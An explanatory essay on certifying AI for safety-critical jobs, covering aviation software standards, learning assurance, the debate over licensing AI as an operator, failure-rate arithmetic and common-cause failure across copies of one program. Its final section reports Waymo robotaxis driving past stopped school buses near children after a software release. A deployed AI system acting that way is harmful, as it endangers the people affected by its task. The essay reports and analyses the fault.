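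Coverage also helps find code that should not be there. Suppose a programmer added a switch for extending the spoilers in the laboratory and forgot to remove it. No requirement mentions the switch, so no test turns it on, and the coverage report shows a condition that never affected the result. The developer then has to remove the switch or justify it.

All this evidence shows how carefully people worked, not how often the software fails, and measuring the failure rate directly would take too long. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) puts the operating experience needed for SIL 4 at 300 million hours without a failure. Ten thousand machines running day and night would need more than three years to reach that total, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

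Careful development doesn't help if the requirements are wrong. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. It touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid on the water instead of spinning up. The software allowed the spoilers to deploy only if there was weight on both main legs or the wheels were spinning fast, so they stayed down for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The software had met its requirements, but investigators could at least read the rule and see why it had failed.

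### What changes when the behaviour is learned

A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its developers collect examples labeled with the right answers, and a training program adjusts the weights until the network's answers are close to those. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe how this approach affects each step of conventional certification. The three are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

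The first problem is with the requirements. For a camera used to detect other aircraft, engineers can write a high-level requirement, such as spotting a light aircraft three kilometres away in daylight. They cannot write the low-level requirements, because nobody can specify which patterns of pixels amount to an aircraft, which is why they need a network. The training examples take the place of the low-level requirements, so a gap in the examples has the same effect as a missing requirement.

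Developers can trace requirements to the code that multiplies a neural network's inputs by its weights, but this code is much the same whether the network detects aircraft or sorts fruit. The network's behaviour depends on the weights, and engineers cannot say which requirement an individual weight serves.

Coverage fails as a check because a network passes it too easily. A network repeats the same few lines of arithmetic whatever the input, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. Many networks do contain a decision, which replaces negative values with zero, but one image will usually produce both negative and positive values and so test both outcomes. A developer could randomise the weights and get the same perfect score. A coverage report would have revealed the forgotten laboratory switch, but it would not reveal an unwanted behaviour that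 a network learned from its examples.

Ordinary tests also provide less evidence about a neural network than about conventional code. If the spoilers extend when the wheels turn at 100 knots, a tester can see from the code that they will extend at 101. A network has no such rule to read, and it may give different answers for two images that look the same to a person. When a programmer changes a line of conventional code, the trace links show which tests to repeat, but retraining can change every weight in a network at once, so developers have no obvious reason to skip any test.

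A trained and frozen network is still deterministic. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace, who described such a network on a conference panel as "same input, same output every time". The network's errors are repeatable, like programming errors, but nobody knows beforehand which inputs will cause them.

Braband and Schäbe suggest treating these errors statistically. Safety engineers already allow for a certain rate of random hardware failures, and part of that allowance could cover the network's mistakes. They give the example of a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement. Suppose measurements of each group follow a bell curve, the two averages are six standard deviations apart, and the system draws the line halfway between them. It will then misclassify about one object in 740, or nearly five an hour at one object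 per second. If every mistake were dangerous, meeting the SIL 4 rate would require the averages to be almost 14 standard deviations apart, and the developers would have to assume the bell curve held far beyond any data they had collected.

A real network has far more inputs, and nobody knows the true curves. Braband and Schäbe therefore want assessors to check that the type of model suits the problem and that the training data represent real use. Good average scores are not enough to show either. Braband and Schäbe cite four small data sets, constructed by the statistician Francis Anscombe, that have almost identical summary statistics but look very different when plotted. The theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. It also doesn't cover the many safety rules that are not continuous. For example,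 spoilers stay down at one wheel speed and extend at a slightly higher one.

### Does IEC 61508 forbid AI?

Outside aviation, the general safety standard IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022). People often cite the standard as a ban on AI in serious safety functions. At SIL 1, the standard is neutral, according to *AI at work* (2021).

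The entry is narrower than this suggests. Braband and Schäbe quote its label as AI for "fault correction", and the entry next to it covers dynamic reconfiguration, in which a control system rearranges itself after something breaks. The concern was that a system repairing itself would become unpredictable. A network that detects people near a robot is doing the job it was designed for, not responding to a fault. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, since a developer may use the technique after justifying it to the assessor. DO-178C does not ban AI at high levels either, although *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* lists it among the standards that do. The obstacle under DO-178C is the lack of acceptable evidence.

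Even on the narrower reading, IEC 61508 gives developers little guidance on machine learning. It is written for predictable software, and *AI at work* points out that it does not cover learning systems. Under the standard, developers look up the SIL and apply the measures listed for that level. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that this hardly works for machine learning, and proposes that developers choose measures for each system and justify them in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

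The edition in force is still the second, from 2010. The entry for its successor in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on Part 1, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027. The new Part 1 will mention AI. Under the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, what the standard requires depends on the "technology class" of the software. The classes come from a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469:

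- Class I is AI that developers can assure with existing safety standards. The new edition would apply to it directly.
- Class II needs extra methods, which are available. The new edition would apply only in combination with another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.
- Class III is AI for which no adequate methods are known. A developer could give a SIL to the hardware it runs on, but the draft does not extend to the software.

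ISO/IEC TS 22440 is not finished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026. The "fault correction" entry is in Part 3 of IEC 61508, and neither BSI's draft scope nor IEC's list of changes to Part 1 mentions it. For now, nothing has changed at SIL 2 and above. When the third edition of IEC 61508 is published, it will probably direct most developers of neural networks to ISO/IEC TS 22440.

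### Learning assurance

Aviation has gone further in working out what evidence could replace trace links and coverage. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approach, called learning assurance, developers must show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, that the trained model performs at a stated level, and that it will handle inputs outside its training data.

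Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. For the camera that looks out for other aircraft, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write the requirements, including how often the system may miss an aircraft. They also define the operational design domain, the light, weather, distances and backgrounds in which it has to work.
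2. They collect images that cover this domain, label the aircraft, check the labels, and divide the images into separate sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. They train the model and record the data, settings and software, so that an auditor can reconstruct how they produced that version.
4. They measure its performance on images it has never processed, and estimate how much worse it could do in service.
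5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which is usually much smaller than the one used for training, and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They test the installed system against the original requirements.

The ordinary software around the model still goes through DO-178C. Trace links for the model still exist, but they run from the requirements to the data and from the data to a particular version of the model. If the system kept missing white gliders against snow, an auditor could check whether the training images had included any, but it would still be impractical to find the weights responsible.

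Step 4 is the hardest to do convincingly. EASA wants a numerical limit on how far performance could fall on new inputs. Testing 3,000 images without a miss would show, with 95 per cent confidence, a miss rate below one in 1,000, by the same rule that made 1,500 flying hours weak evidence about a pilot. Showing a rate below one in a million would require three million images without a miss. The images also have to be independent, which successive frames from the same flight are not, and the result is weak evidence about performance in weather that the test images did not include. EASA has supported a research project, MLEAP, to look for practical ways of establishing such limits.

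EASA is cautious about where it will accept this evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first approve only models trained on labelled examples before installation, and none at DAL A or B. Applicants also can't apply less rigour on the grounds that the network is a small part of a larger system.

The FAA, by contrast, thinks the joint industry standard now in preparation, which follows the same W-shaped approach, focuses too much on development and not enough on the finished model, Bezzecchi and colleagues report. The FAA wants developers to measure the model's expected error, their statistical confidence in its output, and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. They must also show that their data cover the whole range of valid inputs. The FAA has a good point. Under DO-178C, a record of careful work was convincing partly because reviewers could also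 read the code. They cannot read a network in the same way, so developers need to support the record of its training with measurements of what it does.

### What the new rules cover in late 2026

In the meantime, EASA handles applications one at a time through special conditions, which are extra requirements it writes for products its rules did not foresee. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that the agency was already using its machine learning guidance in this way. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* reproduces one such condition, which EASA justifies on the grounds that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover the subject.

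Three documents are meant to put this on a more general footing.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | AI covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, with EASA's responses to comments pending | Supervised and unsupervised learning, in systems that assist people or work with them | Reinforcement learning, hybrid and generative AI, advanced automation |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Apparently still a draft | Supervised learning, frozen before use, up to DAL C | DAL A and B, models that keep learning, reinforcement learning |
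| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | AI in the safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles | No learning method by name |

In supervised learning, the examples come with the right answers. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for patterns in examples without answers, and in reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error from rewards.

EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal would turn the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into detailed specifications for aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first of two proposals, the second of which would fit the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. The comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI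 in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

SAE International and EUROCAE, the standards bodies behind ARP6983/ED-324, set up their joint committee in 2019. The committee first produced a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, on why existing standards could not reliably be used for machine learning. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. A EUROCAE listing gives the end of December 2026. The first issue leaves out human factors and information security, and developers may not use it for functions that the safety assessment puts above DAL C.

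ISO/PAS 8800 is the only one of the three published so far, but it is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. It draws on two older car standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers harm caused by cars in which nothing is broken, for example when a camera cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Most neural network errors are of the second kind. Carmakers had more freedom from the start because ISO 26262 does not mention AI and so does not advise against it, as *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* noted. A February 2026 list from ISO (2026) shows proposals for two new parts, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements.

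Models that keep learning in service are outside ARP6983/ED-324, and the FAA also intends to start with models that stay fixed. A model that changed itself after approval would no longer be the one the authority had examined. Large language models have no clear route to certification either. NPA 2025-07 postpones all generative AI. Developers usually train language models on unlabelled text and then by reinforcement learning, which does not fit this issue of ARP6983/ED-324 because it is limited to supervised learning. In medicine, ISO's (2026) specification on managing the risks of machine-learning devices excludes large language models by name.

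In June 2026, EASA released a new version of its concept paper for applicants. AVweb reports that the paper now includes reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the human may be somewhere else or not present at all. The paper gives applicants an idea of what EASA will expect, but there are no formal rules for them to comply with yet.

### A modest first application

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, built the first machine-learning component to get through the FAA's process, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. The network replaces a conventional software calculation that takes a lot of computing power. The pilots can ignore its advice, so the function is only DAL D.

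Collins first sent the FAA a paper describing the network, the conditions in which it would work, the training data and the test results. After more than a year of discussion, the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document for settling questions its rules do not answer. Ford told the panel that the function was not new and that the point had been to test the certification path. The published accounts come largely from Collins, where Ford and Cofer both work.

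The company chose a good case because the inputs to an altitude calculation are physical quantities with known limits, such as weight and temperature. The conventional calculation also already exists, so engineers can in principle use it to produce as many correct answers as they like for training and testing, which no existing formula can do for camera images.

The low assurance level also helped, because it let Collins avoid most of the steps that don't work for a neural network. At DAL D, DO-178C requires tests against the high-level requirements but no review of the source code and no structural coverage. At DAL C, the developer also has to trace the code to low-level requirements and run every statement in testing, so ARP6983/ED-324 will have to meet stricter demands there than the altitude component did.

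### From one function to a whole job

Learning assurance depends on being able to describe the range of inputs and collect data that cover it. This is realistic for cruise altitude but may be impossible for a captain's job. Suppose developers divide each input into ten bands and want at least one example of every combination. Five inputs give 100,000 combinations, and 20 inputs give a hundred billion billion. A captain takes in far more than 20 things, including radio calls, smells and the behaviour of the other pilot. Developers also cannot collect examples of situations nobody has thought of, such as the combination of failures on Qantas 32. Most of a captain's work is routine, but passengers most need a captain in rare situations like these, which the data would not cover.

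The usual reply is that the job can be certified one part at a time. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* expects manufacturers to start with narrow functions that they can verify thoroughly, then move to more complex ones. Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis, already divides the work this way. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby said that only three functions in its autonomy software use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. The rest use conventional methods, and if a learned function fails, other hardware and software detect the failure and switch to a safe mode. Each function can have its own input range, data and assurance level, and experience with one makes the next easier to assess.

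This is a good answer for functions that engineers can separate, and aviation has already automated much of a pilot's work that way. But part of the operator's job is to decide between the functions, for example when the obstacle detector and the terrain display disagree, or when neither applies. If a human pilot makes that decision, the AI is not the operator. If conventional code makes it, the designers have to foresee the situations in which it will be needed, which they could not do for the whole job. A learned program could make the decision, but its mistakes could destroy the aircraft, so on an airliner it would normally be DAL A. ARP6983/ED-324 stops at DAL C, and its committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for higher levels.

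## Why was licensing AI as an operator judged not to be a near-term path?

Authorities have no agreed way to certify a learned program that does a captain's whole job, so licensing it like a captain may seem the obvious alternative. Lohn considered this in 2020 and decided that it was not a near-term solution. His argument is only two paragraphs long and has three premises:

- Authorities designed examinations, hours of experience and fitness checks for human beings, and these are hard to apply to a program.
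- Human operators differ from one another, which gives some protection against the whole workforce failing in the same way. Copies of one program lack that protection.
- Nobody has the time or money to test every human operator in depth, but a tester can examine a single program in depth, and the results hold for all its copies.

For these reasons Lohn preferred the software standards, even for an AI doing an operator's task. He did call licensing promising, citing a 2014 report from the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

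Some human licensing procedures, such as the medical certificate, would be easy to drop. The examination is harder to adapt because examiners rely on what they already know about people. An examiner who watches a candidate handle an engine failure does not check that the candidate can tell a runway from a river, since any person who can do the first can do the second. That might not be true of a program. An authority would have to design new tests and find out whether they predict performance in service, which would take years, so there is good reason to expect delay even though licensing remains possible.

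The lack of variety among copies counts against AI whether it is certified as software or licensed as an operator. Certified software also runs as identical copies, and every 737 MAX carried the same MCAS. The lack of variety favours software standards only when combined with the premise about testing. If a flaw in one copy is in all of them, the authority should search thoroughly for it before release, and a pilot's practical test is not a thorough search.

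Examiners can test a single program in far more depth than they can test each pilot, which is a large advantage. The pilots' union ALPA represents more than 79,000 pilots (Muntean, 2026, *AI is learning to fly airplanes*). If examiners gave each of them ten hours in a simulator, they would spend about 790,000 hours but have only ten hours of evidence about any one pilot. If they spent those hours on one program and it never failed, they could be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in about 263,000 hours of the kind of flying they simulated.

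But an authority could run the same 790,000-hour test as part of a licensing procedure. The premise shows that testers can learn much more about a program than about a pilot, but it doesn't show that they have to follow DO-178C to do so. A more practical reason to prefer the software standards was that they already existed, while nobody had written a licence for programs.

Even so, the standards did not fit AI closely, and the FAA (2024) acknowledged in slides for an advisory committee that they needed amending. Lohn's judgement is easier to defend as a comparison between software certification, which was incomplete, and operator licensing, which had not been started.

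### How far image classifiers fell short

Lohn then compared AI with the failure rates that safety standards tolerate, using image classification, one of AI's most celebrated successes at the time. Researchers test programs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and count how often the first guess is right ("top-1") or the right answer is among the first five guesses ("top-5"). The best programs of 2020 scored in the high 80s, in per cent, on top-1 and the high 90s on top-5, so even on the easier score they got more than one image in a hundred wrong.

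If each image counts as one use, the top-5 result would be good enough for SIL 1, which allows one failure in ten uses, and the top-1 result would narrowly miss it. But a camera on a vehicle takes pictures continuously, which makes the requirement much harder to meet. At ten images a second, the program would classify 36 million images in 1,000 hours. DAL D, the loosest numerical rate in aviation, allows one failure in that time, which requires an accuracy of about 0.99999997. The loosest grade for cars is a thousand times stricter, allowing one error in 36 billion images.

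Lohn also calculated that, to meet the DAL D rate, a 2020 classifier would need more than ten hours between images if judged on top-5 accuracy, and more than 100 hours if judged on top-1 accuracy. He concluded that AI's problem was reliability rather than testing.

The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every misclassification as a dangerous failure. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, and a car that mistakes one breed of terrier for another will still brake. The calculation also treats each image as a separate chance to fail, although a vehicle normally captures several images of the same object and can combine them.

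Suppose a car must recognise ten obstacles an hour and has one second, or ten images, for each. It fails only if it misses the obstacle in all ten images. The DAL D rate would then allow one missed obstacle in 10,000, which is far easier to achieve than one wrong image in 36 million. If the classifier misses an obstacle in 2 per cent of images and the misses are independent, it will miss an obstacle in all ten images about once in 100 million billion obstacles.

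Successive images are not independent, however. Swain and Guttmann's formulas for dependence between people can illustrate how much this matters, although they were not meant for cameras:

| Dependence between one image and the next | Chance of missing the obstacle in all ten |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 100 million billion |
| High | About 1 in 21,000 |
| Complete | 1 in 50 |

With high dependence, the car would meet the DAL D rate but fall short of the loosest car grade by a factor of nearly 500. If a white lorry looks like bright sky in every image, dependence is complete and the extra images don't help. Lohn's figure can therefore overstate the accuracy needed by a factor of thousands, but developers can't claim a lower requirement without evidence about why their classifier misses things.

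Lohn notes that carmakers may build an ASIL D function from two ASIL B parts, or an ASIL C function from an A part and a B part, if the parts are properly independent. A second camera running the same network would add little, because the network would often make the same mistake with both cameras. Carmakers can also restrict a car to dry, sunny places so that it meets fewer difficult situations.

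These figures also don't help to choose between the two routes. They show that AI would have trouble meeting the standards for components, which apply under the route Lohn preferred. They aren't evidence against licensing, because authorities don't ask pilots for a failure rate.

### When the images get worse

Lohn was more concerned about out-of-distribution inputs, meaning situations unlike those in the data used to train and test a model. Developers usually set aside part of their data for testing, so if the training images contain no snow, the test images probably don't either. Critics often call AI "brittle", meaning that it works well within certain limits and breaks down outside them. Lohn intended his reliability figures to challenge the claim that AI works well within its limits, and he ran an experiment on whether it breaks down outside them.

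Lohn took a thousand random ImageNet images and degraded them in ten ways: three kinds of blur, three kinds of visual noise, darkening, brightening, covering one large patch and covering many small ones. He applied each at ten strengths, the weakest barely noticeable. Five standard neural networks then classified the images, making half a million classifications in all. He had not retrained any of the networks to handle degraded images.

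Accuracy mostly fell gradually. With one type of blur, it declined steadily and then levelled off well above the score for random guessing. Many small patches, which resemble falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same share of the picture. The networks had different weaknesses. Inception and Xception, which have related designs, handled noise about equally well, but Inception did poorly on brightened or darkened images, while Xception behaved more like an unrelated network.

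A gradual decline in accuracy is useful to a certifier because it makes the overall error rate easier to estimate. Suppose a camera system makes errors on 1 per cent of images in clear weather, 5 per cent in light snow and 30 per cent in heavy snow, and these conditions make up 90, 9 and 1 per cent of driving. The overall error rate is 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.3, or 1.65 per cent, and heavy snow causes nearly a fifth of the errors despite being rare. If accuracy collapsed suddenly at some unknown amount of snow, measurements on either side of that point could not support such an estimate. Lohn suggested a new class of SIL along these lines, with grades from "In-Distribution" to "Very Far OOD" and a tolerable failure rate for each.

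But Lohn measured average accuracy over a thousand images, and an average can fall smoothly even if no individual result does. The network might recognise each image up to a certain strength of blur and then get it wrong, with the change coming at a different strength for each image. A passenger in a car approaching one particular obstacle would then still experience a sudden failure. All the degraded images also showed familiar objects, so the experiment doesn't show how a network would respond to something unfamiliar, such as an overturned lorry with its load across the road.

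Lohn did not test people on the same images. He cited an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues in which people did better than networks on most kinds of image degradation, though not always by a clear margin. For speech recognition, he compared people directly with a program, Deep Speech 2, using published results. The figures are the percentage of words that each got wrong.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
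|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud (1992 test) | 3.10 | 5.03 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.94 | 4.85 |
| Indian accents | 22.89 | 22.15 |
| Real background noise | 21.59 | 11.84 |

Lohn describes the program's decline as gradual and comparable in size to people's. This seems generous, because people's error rate slightly more than doubled between the clean recordings and the noisy ones, while the program's rose sevenfold. The program made fewer errors than people on the clean recordings but many more on the noisy ones, so an authority that tested it only on clean recordings would have ranked it above people.

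One remedy is to detect unfamiliar inputs and hand control to someone else. Driver-assistance systems can do this because a driver is available. Lohn points out that a car without a steering wheel cannot hand over to a sleeping passenger and must either swerve or go straight, whatever its camera shows. Detection is therefore least useful when the AI has fully replaced the operator, which is when the question of licensing arises.

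### Why authorities accept people who make mistakes

Lohn admits that one error in a million may be an unfair target for image classifiers, since the best of them already outperformed people on ImageNet. In the best-known human test, in 2014, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy practised on the categories and then got about 5 per cent of 1,500 images wrong, with five guesses for each. Authorities let people with ordinary eyesight and judgement fly airliners, though they would not certify a component with that error rate for a critical function.

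Lohn explains that engineers and regulators have spent a century designing critical systems to accommodate fallible people, so the whole system can be reasonably reliable even though the people in it are not.

This supports the idea that a high error rate need not disqualify an AI. If designers can build a safe plant around a worker credited with answering nine alarms out of ten, they can in principle build one around an equally reliable program. A developer should therefore be able to argue from the reliability of the whole system, including its interlocks, checks and fallbacks, without having to show that the AI almost never errs.

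Replacing a person with a program that makes fewer errors can make an existing system less safe, because the system's other safeguards may not catch the program's errors. Suppose an operator misreads a situation once in 100 occasions, and a monitor using a different instrument catches nine in ten of those mistakes. A mistake then gets through once in 1,000 occasions. Suppose a program that replaces the operator errs half as often, once in 200 occasions, but its errors come from the same instrument the monitor uses, so the monitor misses them all. Mistakes then get through once in 200 occasions, five times as often as before.

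Some safeguards would work equally well for human and AI operators. A lock that prevents anyone from raising the landing gear on the ground works regardless of why the command was given. Other safeguards are designed around typical human errors, such as forgetting a step or pressing the switch next to the right one. A program may rarely make those errors but make others that nobody planned for, so designers would have to find out what kinds of mistakes it makes before they could reuse a system designed for people.

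ImageNet is also a poor measure of the operator's job. Karpathy's mistakes came largely from confusing similar categories, which a driver seldom needs to tell apart. The scores measure skill at labeling photographs, so a program's higher score does not show that it is better than he is at noticing a child between parked cars.

### The FAA's objection to treating AI as a person

Four years after Lohn's paper, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a clearer position. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) lists "Avoid Personification" as one of seven guiding principles and explains it as "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human."

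The main reason is that the FAA holds that an AI may control certain flight functions but is not accountable for anything. Its designer and maintainer are accountable, unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. When automation takes over a person's task, the FAA considers that responsibility shifts from the human operator to the system's designer. People who think of the program as a colleague may assume that it carries some of the responsibility itself.

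In an interview with Adams in *I'm Here to Learn*, Trung Pham, the FAA's chief adviser on AI, used a car's satellite navigation to explain this. The device announces a left turn in a human voice, but the driver decides whether to turn and pays for the damage after a crash. Pham does not want pilots to call such a device a co-pilot and then expect it to take part of the blame.

The FAA also has a practical safety reason. Pilots need to know how their automation works and how it fails, and it fails in notably different ways from a person. A pilot who thinks of the system as another crew member might expect it to make human mistakes, or might try to reason with it. The roadmap therefore allows an AI to perform autopilot functions but not to be a "copilot", and it also avoids the phrase "trust in AI".

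The FAA has kept to this position. About a month after the roadmap's release, Pham told an advisory committee that AI was an engineering tool and not an intelligent being (*FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, 2024). *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (Pham, 2025), a set of slides for a workshop in Paris, changed "tool" to "component" and divided responsibility by role. Those who write the training software are responsible for learning assurance, those who build the model for its behaviour, and those who install it for the final software. The applicant for approval is responsible for the safety of the whole aircraft.

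*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026), a more recent American paper for a meeting of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, presents the FAA's approach to AI. It describes AI systems used to improve safety as "safety-critical components" that support experts and do not make automated safety decisions. The paper is about analysing safety data, including voluntary reports and records of uneventful operations, rather than flying aircraft, so it is only indirect evidence of the FAA's view of AI pilots.

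The principle is a good argument against giving a program a pilot's certificate and leaving everything else unchanged, but a weaker one against the operator route in general. An authority can examine a program, limit where it flies, recheck it and withdraw its permission without believing that it is a person or can take the blame, as long as a company remains answerable for it. Nobody can approve each new version of a system that continues learning in service beforehand, so the FAA's roadmap raises the possibility of monitoring such a system's performance and requiring "recurrent certification", both of which pilots already go through.

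### Has the judgement aged?

The photograph classifiers Lohn discussed are now old. AI systems in 2026 write software and carry out long tasks with little help, which makes them look more like operators but doesn't show how often they succeed.

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. In December 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, succeeded half the time on tasks of almost five hours and 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded half the time on tasks of about two hours and 40 minutes, and 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 32 minutes. The estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that a model can get better at long tasks without becoming more dependable on short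 ones.

Even 80 per cent is a low standard for safety engineering. One failure in five is twice as many as SIL 1 allows. If failures came at a constant rate throughout a task, the 27 minutes could be converted into the length at which the model would meet each per-use SIL:

| Success rate | Matching SIL | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | None | 27 minutes |
| 90 per cent | SIL 1 | 13 minutes |
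| 99 per cent | SIL 2 | 73 seconds |
| 99.9 per cent | SIL 3 | 7 seconds |
| 99.99 per cent | SIL 4 | 0.7 seconds |

The real lengths are probably shorter. If its failure rate were constant, a model that succeeded half the time on tasks of almost five hours would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about an hour and a half. The actual figure was 27 minutes, so the model evidently failed on short tasks more often than a constant rate predicts.

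Newer models can complete longer tasks, but even a few years of rapid progress would not make them reliable enough. Suppose a model could succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks lasting 45 hours, a hundredfold improvement. At a constant failure rate, it would still fail about once every 200 hours, five times as often as DAL D allows.

The objection to Lohn's classifier figures also applies here. METR's tasks are mostly programming and similar computer work, and failing to fix a bug is not equivalent to crashing an aircraft. A developer could also add checks that catch many of the failures. Most programs now being developed to fly aircraft are specialised, and they may be more reliable at their own jobs than a general model is at METR's tasks. METR's measurements are a reason not to assume that a more capable model is ready for an operator's job, but they can't show how well a particular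 program would fly.

None of Lohn's three premises depended on how accurate AI was in 2020, and two of them have hardly changed. A program still runs as identical copies, and testers can still examine it in more depth than they could examine a workforce. The other premise, that operator procedures don't fit AI, could change if an authority writes new procedures, but the FAA has shown little sign of doing so for American aviation.

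In May 2026, Muntean, a journalist and pilot, flew in a small Cessna controlled by an AI system from Merlin Labs. The system listened to instructions from a mock air traffic controller and replied over the radio. It did much of a pilot's work, but the aircraft was labelled experimental, and a human test pilot sat at the controls and said "Authorize" before it turned. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems at Stanford University, told Muntean that the technology was promising but the industry had "a long way to go" to harden it and establish trust.

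Regulators want more automation in the cockpit, but they are pursuing it through the software route. In June 2026 the FAA and its European counterpart agreed to speed up the introduction of automated flight deck technologies by streamlining how they approve the technology, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026).

Lohn's estimate has held for six years in aviation, although he may have been too hopeful about certifying AI as software. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years (2027 to 2029), given focused research. That timeline covered only systems that stop learning before they enter service.

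## What changes when every operator is a copy of the same program?

Suppose a thousand drivers meet the same awkward situation, and each has a 0.001 probability of getting it wrong. On average, one of them will. If a thousand copies of a program that gets one such situation in 1,000 wrong replace the drivers, the average is still one error, but the copies all succeed or fail together.

| | A thousand independent drivers | A thousand copies |
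|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no errors | 37 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Chance of ten or more errors | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a thousand errors | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

Copies of the same program do better on most days but far worse on a few, which matters because cities, hospitals and airports can cope with one mistake much more easily than a thousand at once. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate parts or operators fail for the same reason.

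Real operators fall between the two columns. Human drivers' failures can also share a cause, such as black ice or a badly placed sign, and two copies of a program rarely receive exactly the same input. The best evidence on where a real fleet falls between the columns comes from Waymo, the Alphabet company that provides most of the driverless taxi (robotaxi) rides in the United States.

### School buses and closed lanes

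American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October.

Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, and so drive on. The older feature had not caused this problem before, and the new prediction method may have worked well in other situations, but the combination led cars to pass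 stopped school buses.

All 3,067 driverless cars had the fault, but each showed it only when it met a school bus in certain circumstances. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for the fault between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. The company installed a correction in every car between 5 and 17 November, without taking any to a garage, and filed a formal recall in December.

The violations continued. The Austin school district counted its 20th on 1 December (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025), and Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the roads while children were boarding and leaving buses. By late January, Austin had counted 23 violations and Atlanta nine (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). Atlanta's count goes back to May 2025, three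 months before the faulty release, so that release may not explain every violation.

The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later violation with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms; five human drivers also passed the bus.

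In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer defended the cars by saying he was confident they did better around school buses than people. He also mentioned that human drivers in Austin commit more than 10,000 violations a year. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals can't be compared without knowing how often each group met a stopped bus.

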